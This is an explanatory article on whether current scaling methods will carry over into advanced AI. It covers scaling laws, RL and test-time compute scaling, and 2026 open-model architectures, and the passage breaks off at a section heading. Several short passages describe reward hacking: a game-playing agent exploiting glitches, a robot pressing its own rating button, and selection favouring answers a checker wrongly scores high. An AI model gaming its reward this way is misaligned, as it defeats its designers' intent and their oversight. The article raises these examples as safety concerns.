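# Whether today's scalable machine learning methods will be part of advanced AI systems

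## The claim and its three steps

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns the rules of a task from data instead of having a programmer write them. Some current methods keep improving as developers give them more data and more compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model). Since at least 2016, AI safety researchers have argued that these methods will therefore probably be part of advanced AI systems, meaning systems that would do most intellectual work at least as well as human experts. They have also argued that experiments on today's models can reveal something about advanced AI systems before anyone builds them. Much safety research depends on this argument because researchers can only experiment on models that already exist.

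The argument has three steps:

1. A method improves steadily as developers add compute and data.
2. The method will therefore probably be part of advanced AI systems.
3. What researchers find out about the method today therefore bears on those systems.

Each step can fail on its own. The improvement may level off, or the measured error may keep falling without the method getting better at anything people want done. A method that keeps improving may still be replaced if a rival gets more out of the same compute. And the method may be used in advanced systems while a finding about it no longer holds. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, warn against safety measures that work only because a model is ignorant of some discoverable fact or cannot think of a particular strategy. A more capable model of the same kind would defeat such measures.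 They also describe a program that learns to play a video game from its score. If it becomes good enough to find glitches that yield very high scores, it exploits them instead of playing the game as its designers intended. In that case the method has scaled and developers have kept it, but the reassuring result from the weaker program no longer holds.

The third step can also hold even if the second fails. A finding about how any learner behaves when its reward only roughly matches what its designers want could apply to a system that uses none of today's methods, so a change of methods would not by itself make every present finding worthless.

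### How developers make a model in 2026

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called parameters. The input passes through a series of layers, and each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by parameters, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear rule to the sums. *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"*, on the blog Cold Takes, explains parameters with an example of linear regression that has only two, a and b. Each choice of values, such as a = 24.578 and b = 3.87, gives one candidate model, and a direct calculation finds the best one. Nobody has such a calculation for a large neural network, so developers search for good values by gradient descent.

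In gradient descent, the training program measures the model's error on some examples, computes whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower that error, and shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times with other examples. Each update can be written as θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the error, ∇L for the slopes of the error with respect to each parameter, and η for the size of the move.

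Developers first apply this to prediction, in a stage called pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text, mostly written by people, and assigns a probability to every possible next piece (a word or part of a word). Its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, which is about 1.39 for a probability of one quarter and 0.69 for one half. Good prediction can demand a lot. For example, to predict the last line of a worked sum, it helps to be able to do the sum. The network is usually a transformer, a 2017 design in which every position in a text can use information from the others through an operation called attention. Attention compares positions in pairs, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons.

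A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to change that. They fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error on a reward signal. In RL, the model attempts a task, such as writing a program. An automatic check or a judge scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In language models, gradient descent usually makes these adjustments, as it does in pretraining, but the signal comes from the scores rather than from existing text.

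*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, describes this sequence as the current paradigm. According to the report, the stages after general pretraining, which often use synthetic RL tasks and carefully selected data, had begun over the preceding year to match and overtake pretraining in compute use. "Scaling" in 2026 can therefore mean doing much more RL on a model of about the same size.

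After training, developers freeze the parameters. The model can still do better on a problem if it uses more compute while answering (test-time compute), for instance by writing a longer chain of reasoning or by producing several attempts and searching among them. Developers also connect the model to document retrieval and to tools such as code interpreters. None of this changes the parameters, so whatever the model works out in one session is gone in the next unless something outside the network stores it.

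### A component or the whole system

The claim that today's methods will be part of advanced AI systems has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, scaling those methods is enough to build such systems. In the weak version, the methods will be one part among others, which may not exist yet.

In Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, Hassabis addressed both versions of the claim in one answer. He was sure that the final systems would need large foundation models, which are broadly pretrained models that developers can adapt to many tasks. He was unsure whether they are "a key component or the only component" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have. If pushed, he would say that one or two more big innovations are necessary. He had told Axios much the same about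 a month earlier, in *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). There he said that existing models must be scaled up at a minimum, and guessed that one or two breakthroughs on the level of the transformer would also prove necessary. This is an informed guess, but Hassabis heads a company that builds foundation models, which gives him reasons other than evidence to be sure that they matter.

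Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is closer to the strong version. According to a summary of his interview with Patel (2026), *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he still holds a hypothesis he formed in 2017 that a handful of inputs matter most, including compute, the quantity and quality of data, the length of training and an objective that scales. He also argues that RL improves with scale in the same way as pretraining. This strong version is already broader than the narrowest one, a larger pretrained transformer and nothing else, which hardly anyone now defends. Genewein and colleagues reject the narrowest version and report a fairly broad consensus that even the full recipe of 2026, with post-training, test-time compute and tools, will not reach human-level AGI without further ingredients.

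In the game of Go, the weak version came true but the strong one did not. DeepMind (2017) built AlphaGo Zero, a program that started from random play and learned only from games against itself. It won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion. Its neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of who will win, v. The program chooses moves by combining this network with a search procedure, which looks ahead, using the network to select promising lines of play and evaluate the resulting positions, and produces improved move probabilities, π.

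The search also shapes the training. For AlphaZero, a close successor, Silver (2017) gives the error that gradient descent reduces:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result of the game (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), so the first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. The last term discourages large parameter values, and c sets how strongly. Learning from the search improves the network, which in turn makes the search work better.

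The first program to beat the best human Go players combined a neural network trained by gradient descent with a search procedure that its builders had designed by hand. A prediction some years earlier that the program would include such a network would have been right, but a prediction that a big enough network would be the entire program would have been wrong. This does not show that the search was indispensable in principle, and Go has exact rules and a clear winner, which most human work lacks. The case also shows how the weak version limits the third step of the argument. Experiments on the network alone could have shown which moves it favours, but one has to study the network and the search together to learn how the program plays when the search leads it to choose other moves.

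### Where the claim comes from

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, had long worked on general theory meant to apply to advanced AI systems whether or not they resembled present machine learning. In May 2016 it announced a second programme for the case in which they would, and assigned half its research team to it (MIRI 2016). Its stated reason was that recent progress in deep learning (machine learning with large neural networks) suggested that fairly simple methods could be very powerful and general.

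Taylor and colleagues' *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which set out the programme, defines an "ML system" as one that uses algorithms qualitatively similar to modern machine learning. Such a system can also contain much else, so the definition fits both the weak and strong versions.

Jessica Taylor, the paper's first author, stated the underlying assumption more openly in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk that MIRI published in February 2017. She assumed that future systems would probably look in many ways like more powerful versions of present ones and would still rely heavily on something like deep learning. For readers who doubt this, a footnote adds that AGI may differ from modern machine learning in most respects, but that its machine learning parts are easier to study now and unlikely to become completely irrelevant. Taylor was not confident in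 the assumption, but she thought it plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives.

She modelled a future system by taking a current one and supposing that its scores keep rising. In one example, a robot makes sandwiches and a person rates them. A weak robot can raise its rating only by making better sandwiches, but a sufficiently capable one could take the rating button and press it itself. This exercise finds a problem that a test on the weak robot would miss. But the model is limited because it varies only the system's competence and keeps the design fixed, so it can't be used to find problems that a new design would introduce.

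In November 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, introduced the term "prosaic AGI", which later writers have mostly used. He defined it as AI that can replicate human behaviour and involves no qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He expected developers to learn a lot about architectures and optimisation along the way, but he counted this as detail rather than qualitatively new ideas. He put the chance that someone would build prosaic AGI at more than 10%, and added that another kind of AGI would probably use many of the same techniques.

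The transformer did not exist when he wrote. By his definition it seems to be one of the details, since it is a new architecture and hardly a new theory of intelligence. Hassabis uses it as his standard for a big breakthrough. So AGI could require one or two more breakthroughs of that size and still be prosaic, and the two men may disagree less than they seem to.

### Evolution or paradigm shift

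Genewein and colleagues try to draw the line explicitly. They count as evolutions of the current paradigm those changes on which a very large research community is already at work with frontier-scale models. Their examples are:

- near-unlimited context, through recurrence, working memory or retrieval of stored activations;
- continual learning, in which a model goes on learning during use and keeps what it learned before;
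- training agents to make robust decisions in interactive environments.

They think some of these will be necessary for human-level AGI. A paradigm shift is a more dramatic change, such as a completely new architecture or optimisation procedure, and they expect one mainly if the current paradigm hits a ceiling. They speculate about spiking neurons on brain-like chips, analogue computing, pretraining by RL instead of by prediction, explicit world models (representations of how an environment changes, including in response to actions), and designs that escape basic limits on what current architectures can compute. They lean towards expecting the paradigm to grow more by adding components than by being replaced, though they do not rule out problems that would force larger changes.

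The criterion depends partly on how many people are working on an idea, so a radical proposal can become an evolution by growing popular. Others draw the line differently. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) defines a paradigm shift as the replacement or augmentation of the present neural paradigm. It includes test-time search, which Genewein and colleagues already consider standard practice, so the field has been through a shift in the last few years by its definition but not by theirs. Sources also differ on continual learning, which the DeepMind report classes as an evolution, while Hassabis, who runs the company, names it among the things that the next big breakthroughs would have to deliver.

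A forecast that "the paradigm will last" is therefore hard to assess until the forecaster has said which changes would count against it. Under the narrower usage, where a shift means replacing the paradigm rather than adding to it or exchanging a part, the forecast can at least be proved wrong. The step from methods to findings depends more on which part changes than on whether the change counts as a shift. If developers replaced attention with an operation whose compute needs grow only in proportion to the length of the text, gradient descent, pretraining and RL would all remain. Reward hacking, where a model scores well on the measured reward without doing what its designers wanted, would very likely remain too. Giving up training on large collections of existing text would matter more, since a model's knowledge and habits come largely from that text, and many of the findings about them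 depend on it.

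## What it means for a method to scale well

A method scales well if its error keeps falling as compute and data increase over a wide range, at a rate that developers can predict from small runs. Developers can usually afford to train a model at their largest scale only once, so they want to know beforehand how good it will be, how many parameters to give it and how much text to train it on. They estimate this with a scaling law, a formula they fit to the results of many smaller runs.

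### The law for pretraining

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known scaling law. They trained over 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a language model predicts). They then described the final pretraining error, L, by this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

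- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. Even a perfect predictor cannot know for certain which word a writer will choose next.
- A/N^α is the extra error that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra error that comes from training it for a limited time on a limited sample of text.

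A and B set how large these two penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink. If α is 0.34, doubling the number of parameters cuts the size penalty by about a fifth. Training takes C ≈ 6ND arithmetic operations, because running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token and working out the adjustments takes about four more.

There are two sets of constants for this formula. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published chart, and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The constants differ mainly because the program that fitted the original set stopped too early, as the original team confirmed.

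Take Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their advice. It has 70 billion parameters and saw 1.4 trillion tokens, so C is about 5.9 × 10²³. A tenfold rise in compute allows about 3.16 times as many parameters and 3.16 times as many tokens. The formula then gives these values (rounded):

| | 2022 constants | 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Size penalty | 0.085 | 0.081 |
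| Data penalty | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| **Predicted error** | **1.921** | **1.974** |
| Size penalty with 10 times the compute | 0.058 | 0.055 |
| Data penalty with 10 times the compute | 0.102 | 0.049 |
| **Predicted error with 10 times the compute** | **1.854** | **1.921** |

With either set of constants, ten times the compute removes about a third of the error above the floor. This looks small in absolute terms, since with the 2022 constants the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token rises from about 14.6% to 15.7%. The two fits also disagree about Chinchilla's own error by 0.053, about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would reduce it. So the formula predicts the rate of improvement better than it predicts the floor.

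The constants also determine how to divide a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens. Within that budget, 1% more parameters means about 1% fewer tokens. The division is best when this exchange neither helps nor hurts, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. For Chinchilla, both sides come to about 0.028 with the 2024 constants, so the model was close to the optimum at 20 tokens per parameter. With the 2022 constants, they are 0.029 and 0.041, which implies a smaller model trained on more text, at about 70 tokens per parameter. This contradicted two other methods in the same 2022 paper, which supported a ratio of about 20. The refit removes the contradiction, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the original advice held up under perturbations to the analysis.

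In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues disagreed, and traced the difference partly to the learning rate (the η of the gradient descent formula), which developers usually lower as training proceeds. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made the runs on less data look worse than they needed to. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, but had a quarter of the parameters and about four times the data. Both were transformers, and Chinchilla did better across a large range of tests. A scaling curve therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the method, and a poor curve may only mean that nobody has found a good recipe yet.

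### Why the slope matters more than the starting point

If developers always divide their compute optimally, the error above the floor falls as a power of C. The exponent is αβ/(α + β), or about 0.18 with the 2024 constants. It is the steepness of the curve when both axes are logarithmic, and a method with a steeper curve eventually overtakes one that starts with lower error.

Suppose one method's error is 4C^(−0.05) and another's is 8C^(−0.10), where C is the number of units of compute. With one unit, the second method has twice the error of the first. With a thousand units, its error is still higher, at 4.0 against 2.8. Both errors are 2 at C = 2²⁰, or about a million units. At 2³⁰ units, about a billion, the second method's error is 1.0 and the first's is 1.4. The first method would need 2⁴⁰ units to reach 1.0, over a thousand times as much compute.

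A researcher who compared these methods at a thousand units would have picked the wrong one. But extrapolating from small runs can also give a badly wrong answer, because the crossing point is very sensitive to the slopes. If the steeper method's exponent were 0.09 instead of 0.10, the crossing would move from a million units to 34 million, and at 0.08 it would move to about ten billion. Besiroglu and colleagues report standard errors of 0.02 on both α and β, even with 240 runs. The example also leaves out the floor. If two methods had different floors, the one with the lower floor would eventually perform better, whatever their slopes.

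### How architectures have compared

Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage about as well as transformers did, but they stopped improving after roughly the first hundred tokens. Transformers kept improving with more context, and the gap grew with model size. This comparison is more convincing than two fitted lines alone because it also shows that the difference comes from how well each design uses longer context.

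In vision, transformers overtook convolutional networks as the pretraining data grew. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) compared the two. The design of convolutional networks assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. After pretraining on about 1.3 million images, the transformers did worse than convolutional networks of similar size. With about 300 million images they did better, and they reached the same accuracy with two to four times less compute. The natural explanation is that a network with built-in assumptions doesn't have to learn them, which helps most when data is scarce.

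The 2020 comparison may have understated how well convolutional networks can perform, though. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) pretrained convolutional networks on about four billion images, with compute budgets similar to those of the large vision transformers, and got comparable results. So the 2020 result is good evidence that transformers scale well on images, but weaker evidence that convolutional networks do not.

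*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest comparison of the three. It covers ten designs, including several modified transformers and some networks without attention, each trained at a range of sizes. The best design changed with scale. The plain transformer was often not the best at a given size, but it improved most reliably as size grew. This may help explain why so many published improvements to the transformer never replaced it, since most research groups can only afford to test at sizes where a modification that improves less with size still looks good.

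Researchers now judge alternatives to the standard language model in the same way. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares standard models, which write from left to right, with diffusion models, which fill in and refine many positions at once. It uses the standard model's scaling curve as a reference and separates constant-factor gaps from differences in exponent. An alternative that is worse by a constant factor needs the same multiple of the standard model's compute at every scale to match its performance, whereas one with a worse exponent falls further behind as compute grows.

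### How reinforcement learning scales

In RL on problems with checkable answers, developers usually measure the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. It cannot exceed 100%, so a curve that levels off is a natural choice. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used this one:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

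R₀ is the pass rate before RL, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. (These are not the A and B of the pretraining law.) Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60% and B is 2, which is close to some of the fitted values. It reaches 40% at C_mid, 52% at twice that compute, 58% at four times and almost 60% at ten times. Beyond that point, more compute adds practically nothing, and only a higher ceiling would help.

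Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). Most used a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems. The researchers kept 1,000 problems out of training and measured the model's pass rate on these every 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each problem. In their longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. In a comparison with other published recipes, their recipe had a ceiling of 0.61, and three repeated runs suggested an error margin of about ±0.02.

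They also found that some options started out behind but overtook others as compute grew. Small batches of problems gave faster progress at first, but larger batches did better with more compute. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its final performance. In one set-up, more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the fitted performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, so even a software detail can affect where a method appears to stop improving.

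This is the best evidence that RL on language models can be predictable, but a doubling of compute is a short extrapolation. The ceiling was also fitted to one model and one collection of problems, and the held-out problems came from the same collection. A ceiling fitted this way isn't a limit on RL as a method. A larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute.

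The data may not even show a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both a curve that levels off and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to RL runs on Qwen3-14B, an openly available model. Both fitted the observed range well, although the straight line has no ceiling. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point about their own experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They use the straight line because most of their runs were too short to show where the curve would level off.

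To study how pretraining affects later RL, Shen and colleagues pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then trained them by RL on chess puzzles. The lower a model's pretraining error, the higher its score after a given amount of RL. At the largest RL budgets, the ranking by pretraining error matched the ranking by final score almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. Among the best runs of a 20-million-parameter model, the share of compute that went to RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. They found a similar pattern in mathematics with a single 1-billion-parameter language model at different stages of pretraining. These models are tiny by 2026 standards, but the result suggests that RL adds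 to the value of pretraining rather than replacing it.

The same experiments show that the apparent gain depends on the measure. RL clearly raised the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt, but for all except the smallest model, it barely changed the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, and sometimes lowered it. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had been very unlikely, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

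Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied how to allocate compute in RL, using about 120,000 GPU-hours and three small language models. As total compute grew, the best number of attempts at each problem per update also rose, but only up to a point. In one series, 512 attempts remained the best choice even though they tried up to 2,048. They argue that this is expected when the model and the set of problems are fixed, much as a larger network stops helping if the data does not grow with it.

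In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) studied scaling outside language models by training networks from scratch on two video games. Average game scores extrapolated poorly, since rewards need not track learning smoothly. So they compared each pair of trained agents on the same game levels, counted which scored higher, and turned the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. These ratings rose by about 241 points in one game and 224 in the other for every tenfold increase in compute, and the trend predicted results at up to a hundred times the compute. But in one game the best model size did not rise steadily with compute, and the researchers argue against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary reinforcement learning environments.

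Amodei's view that RL improves with scale in the same way as pretraining has only partial support. With a stable training recipe, RL can improve about as predictably as pretraining. But the published RL curves cover much narrower ranges of scale, and they depend heavily on the starting model and the supply of suitable problems.

### How test-time compute scales

Test-time compute can be used for one longer line of reasoning or for many complete answers, from which a vote or a checker selects one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes both from a search that compares unfinished answers and continues only the promising ones.

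Repeated sampling has the simplest mathematics. If a model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.1 and k = 10, this is 65%. But using the average success rate of a whole test in this formula can give the wrong answer. If the model solves half the problems with probability 0.2 per attempt and never solves the rest, its average is also 0.1, yet with ten attempts per problem it solves only about 45% of them, and it cannot solve more than half with any number of attempts.

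Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, allow for this spread in difficulty and offer two models of repeated sampling. The simpler one adds a term to the pretraining law:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L is the error on a task after k attempts, and G and γ play the same roles as the other constants. Since each attempt takes about 2N operations per token, a smaller model can make more attempts for the same money. In the fits, which used 106 models with fewer than a billion parameters, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. The best model size therefore depends on how its developers will use the model.

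Test-time compute can partly replace model size. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that a small model with test-time compute adjusted to each problem's difficulty could beat one 14 times larger at equal compute, on problems where the small model already had some success. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters. No strategy was best in every case, but the best result for each type of model rose steadily with the compute budget.

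A particular strategy can still get worse with more compute. The formula for k attempts counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but a user needs to know which attempt is right. As Hariri and colleagues explain, an imperfect checker lets through more wrong answers as the number of candidates grows, and choosing the highest-scoring candidate can favour answers that the checker mistakenly scores highly, which is reward hacking without any training. Repeated sampling therefore scales best where answers can be checked reliably with little compute, as with formal proofs.

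### From lower error to new abilities

Nobody wants a lower pretraining error for its own sake, and the pretraining law does not contain any abilities. To predict a test score, researchers need a second formula that connects error to accuracy. Roberts and colleagues use an S-shaped one for this:

accuracy = θ₂ / (1 + exp(θ₁(L − θ₀)))

Accuracy hardly changes while the error L is far above θ₀. It climbs as L falls past θ₀, then levels off at θ₂. A smooth fall in error can therefore produce a fairly abrupt rise in accuracy. Researchers need some models that have begun to succeed at the task to estimate θ₀ and θ₂, so the method is least useful for abilities that no model has yet.

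The first formula can fail too. Genewein and colleagues call scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range but note that simple ones sometimes break down. They cite *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), which joins several power laws with smooth bends. Such curves can describe cases that a single power law cannot, including errors that rise before they fall again. But data from before a sharp bend may not be enough to predict it.

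A good fit does little to prevent this. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with an alternative on several collections of training runs. In one incomplete collection, the Chinchilla formula explained 95% of the variation, yet its error on the most distant extrapolations was about six times that of the alternative. With the complete collection, the two formulas did about equally well on those extrapolations. So a forecast's reliability depends on which runs researchers could afford, as well as on the method they are studying.

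The best-known dispute is about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One example is arithmetic, where versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, scored close to zero over a wide range of sizes before scores jumped at 13 billion parameters.

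This matters for safety because developers plan their tests around what the next model might be able to do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, assumes that general ability will not make large jumps when compute and research effort grow gradually. A jump in three-digit addition would not refute this assumption, which concerns only general ability, but a jump in one dangerous skill could still catch a developer unprepared.

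*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of the jumps in ability came from the way researchers scored answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the test accepts it only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 80% to 90% to 95%, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 11% to 35% to 60%. GPT-3's progress looked smooth when it got partial credit for nearly correct sums. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests occurred under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing or close to it.

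The argument is a convincing account of what happens inside the model, but the jumps still matter. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, so the jump is real to a user who needs a working program. The argument does provide a way to anticipate the jump, by measuring partial progress.

Later work shows that this is harder than it sounds. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until pretraining error fell below a threshold, even with smoother scoring. Schaeffer and other colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, identified a further problem with multiple-choice tests. The score depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong answers listed, which may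 change unpredictably even as the probability of the right answer rises smoothly.

A more practical approach is to fine-tune small models on a task and see how soon the ability appears. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that fine-tuning brings out an ability in weaker models than would otherwise show it. They could sometimes use this shift to predict when the ability would appear without fine-tuning, in models trained with up to four times as much compute. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold every year, so the method might give a developer roughly a year's warning.

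## Which older methods are inside the systems of 2026

If methods that scale well tend to last, those that scaled well around 2017 should still be in use. Several companies publish the parameters of their large models and describe how they built them, so anyone can check each part of the training recipe. DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Kimi K3, all open Chinese models from 2026, are especially useful for this.

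The leading closed laboratories publish little about their designs. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, architecture and training method, and this secrecy has since become normal. The open models are also somewhat weaker than the best closed ones. DeepSeek-AI (2026) estimates in *DeepSeek-V4* that its model trails the frontier by about three to six months. A closed laboratory could have replaced one of the parts below without outsiders knowing.

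### Gradient descent and its optimisers

Backpropagation computes the slopes in the gradient descent formula. It starts from the error and works backwards through the layers, applying the chain rule of calculus at each one. The algorithm became widely known in 1986, and developers of large models still use it in essentially the same form.

The way they turn slopes into adjustments has changed. In 2017 the usual choice was Adam, which Kingma and Ba had introduced in 2014. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the slope, m, and of its square, v, and moves the parameter by about ηm/√v. A parameter with a steady slope of 0.001 therefore moves as far as one with a steady slope of 1.

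Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on whole matrices of parameters instead. Any matrix of averaged slopes can be written as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of M in each direction. Muon sets all the strengths to about 1, so weak directions count as much as strong ones. Computing U and V directly would be slow, so the training program scales M down and repeatedly applies a formula that changes each strength s as follows:

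s → as + bs³ + cs⁵

DeepSeek-V4 uses a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315 for the first eight rounds, then a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5 for the last two. A strength of 0.1 rises to 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two. It then moves between about 0.7 and 1.1 until the last two rounds bring it to 1.00.

*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports pretraining a trillion-parameter model on 15.5 trillion tokens with a variant of Muon and no sudden jumps in error. DeepSeek-AI credits Muon with faster and more stable training, but still uses AdamW, a 2017 revision of Adam, for some parts of the model, including the first and last layers. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a similar division. Muon has largely replaced Adam in these models, but it is still a form of gradient descent.

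### Residual connections

In 2015 He and colleagues made very deep networks trainable by adding each layer's input to its output:

x_(l+1) = x_l + F_l(x_l)

Here x_l is the input to layer l and F_l is what the layer computes. Because of the addition, the slopes can pass back through many layers without fading away. The first transformers used these residual connections too, and they changed little for about a decade. All three of the 2026 models modify them. DeepSeek-V4 uses this version:

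X_(l+1) = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)

X_l now holds several parallel streams of numbers. A_l combines them into one input for the layer, C_l distributes the layer's output among them, and B_l mixes them. This is the 2015 formula when there is a single stream and A_l, B_l and C_l all equal 1. DeepSeek-AI found that training models with many layers often became unstable when B_l was unrestricted. It therefore requires the entries of B_l to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1, so B_l can average the streams without amplifying them.

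Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has four such streams and a gate that controls what each layer reads from them. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that each layer in Kimi K3 can draw selectively on earlier layers instead of summing them all equally. All three designs keep the shortcut around each layer and make it more flexible.

### Attention and its cheaper substitutes

In the 2017 transformer, every layer applies attention to the whole text. Each position provides a query, a key and a value. The layer compares each query with the keys and averages the values, weighted by how well their keys match it. When the model writes, it has to store all previous keys and values, so memory use grows with the length of the text.

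In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, only one layer in four does this. The other three use Gated DeltaNet, which stores what has come before in a table S of fixed size. For each new token, the layer first fades the table by a factor α. It then looks up what the table holds under the new key k, compares this with the new value v, and writes a share β of the difference:

S_t = αS_(t−1) + βk(v − αS_(t−1)ᵀk)ᵀ

If k has length 1 and β is close to 1, looking up k immediately afterwards returns almost exactly v. But later tokens with similar keys will partly overwrite v, and a fixed-size table cannot keep every detail of a long text. This is why the Qwen Team keeps some layers with attention over the whole text.

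To test the design, the team trained three models with 25 billion parameters on 480 billion tokens each. The model with attention in every layer averaged 49.9% on nine benchmarks. A model in which three-quarters of the layers attended only to the most recent 128 tokens averaged 51.2%. The Gated DeltaNet version averaged 53.8% and beat the full-attention model on eight of the nine benchmarks. Saving compute did not reduce quality here, but this is one comparison at one size, run by the model's own developers. The team also notes that the comparison doesn't show which component caused each improvement.

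Late in pretraining, the team also reduces the computation in the remaining attention layers. A small network scores blocks of earlier text, and each position attends only to the highest-scoring blocks. At a length of one million tokens, this makes the attention operation 7.6 times faster when the model processes input and 4.9 times faster when it generates text.

DeepSeek-V4 merges the stored keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one entry, instead of using recurrent layers of this kind. Some layers merge a few tokens and select the most relevant entries, while others merge many more and use all the entries. With a context of a million tokens, the larger version of the model needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the stored keys and values that its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, needs. Kimi's model card lists 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention, a relative of Gated DeltaNet,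 and 24 layers of more conventional attention.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

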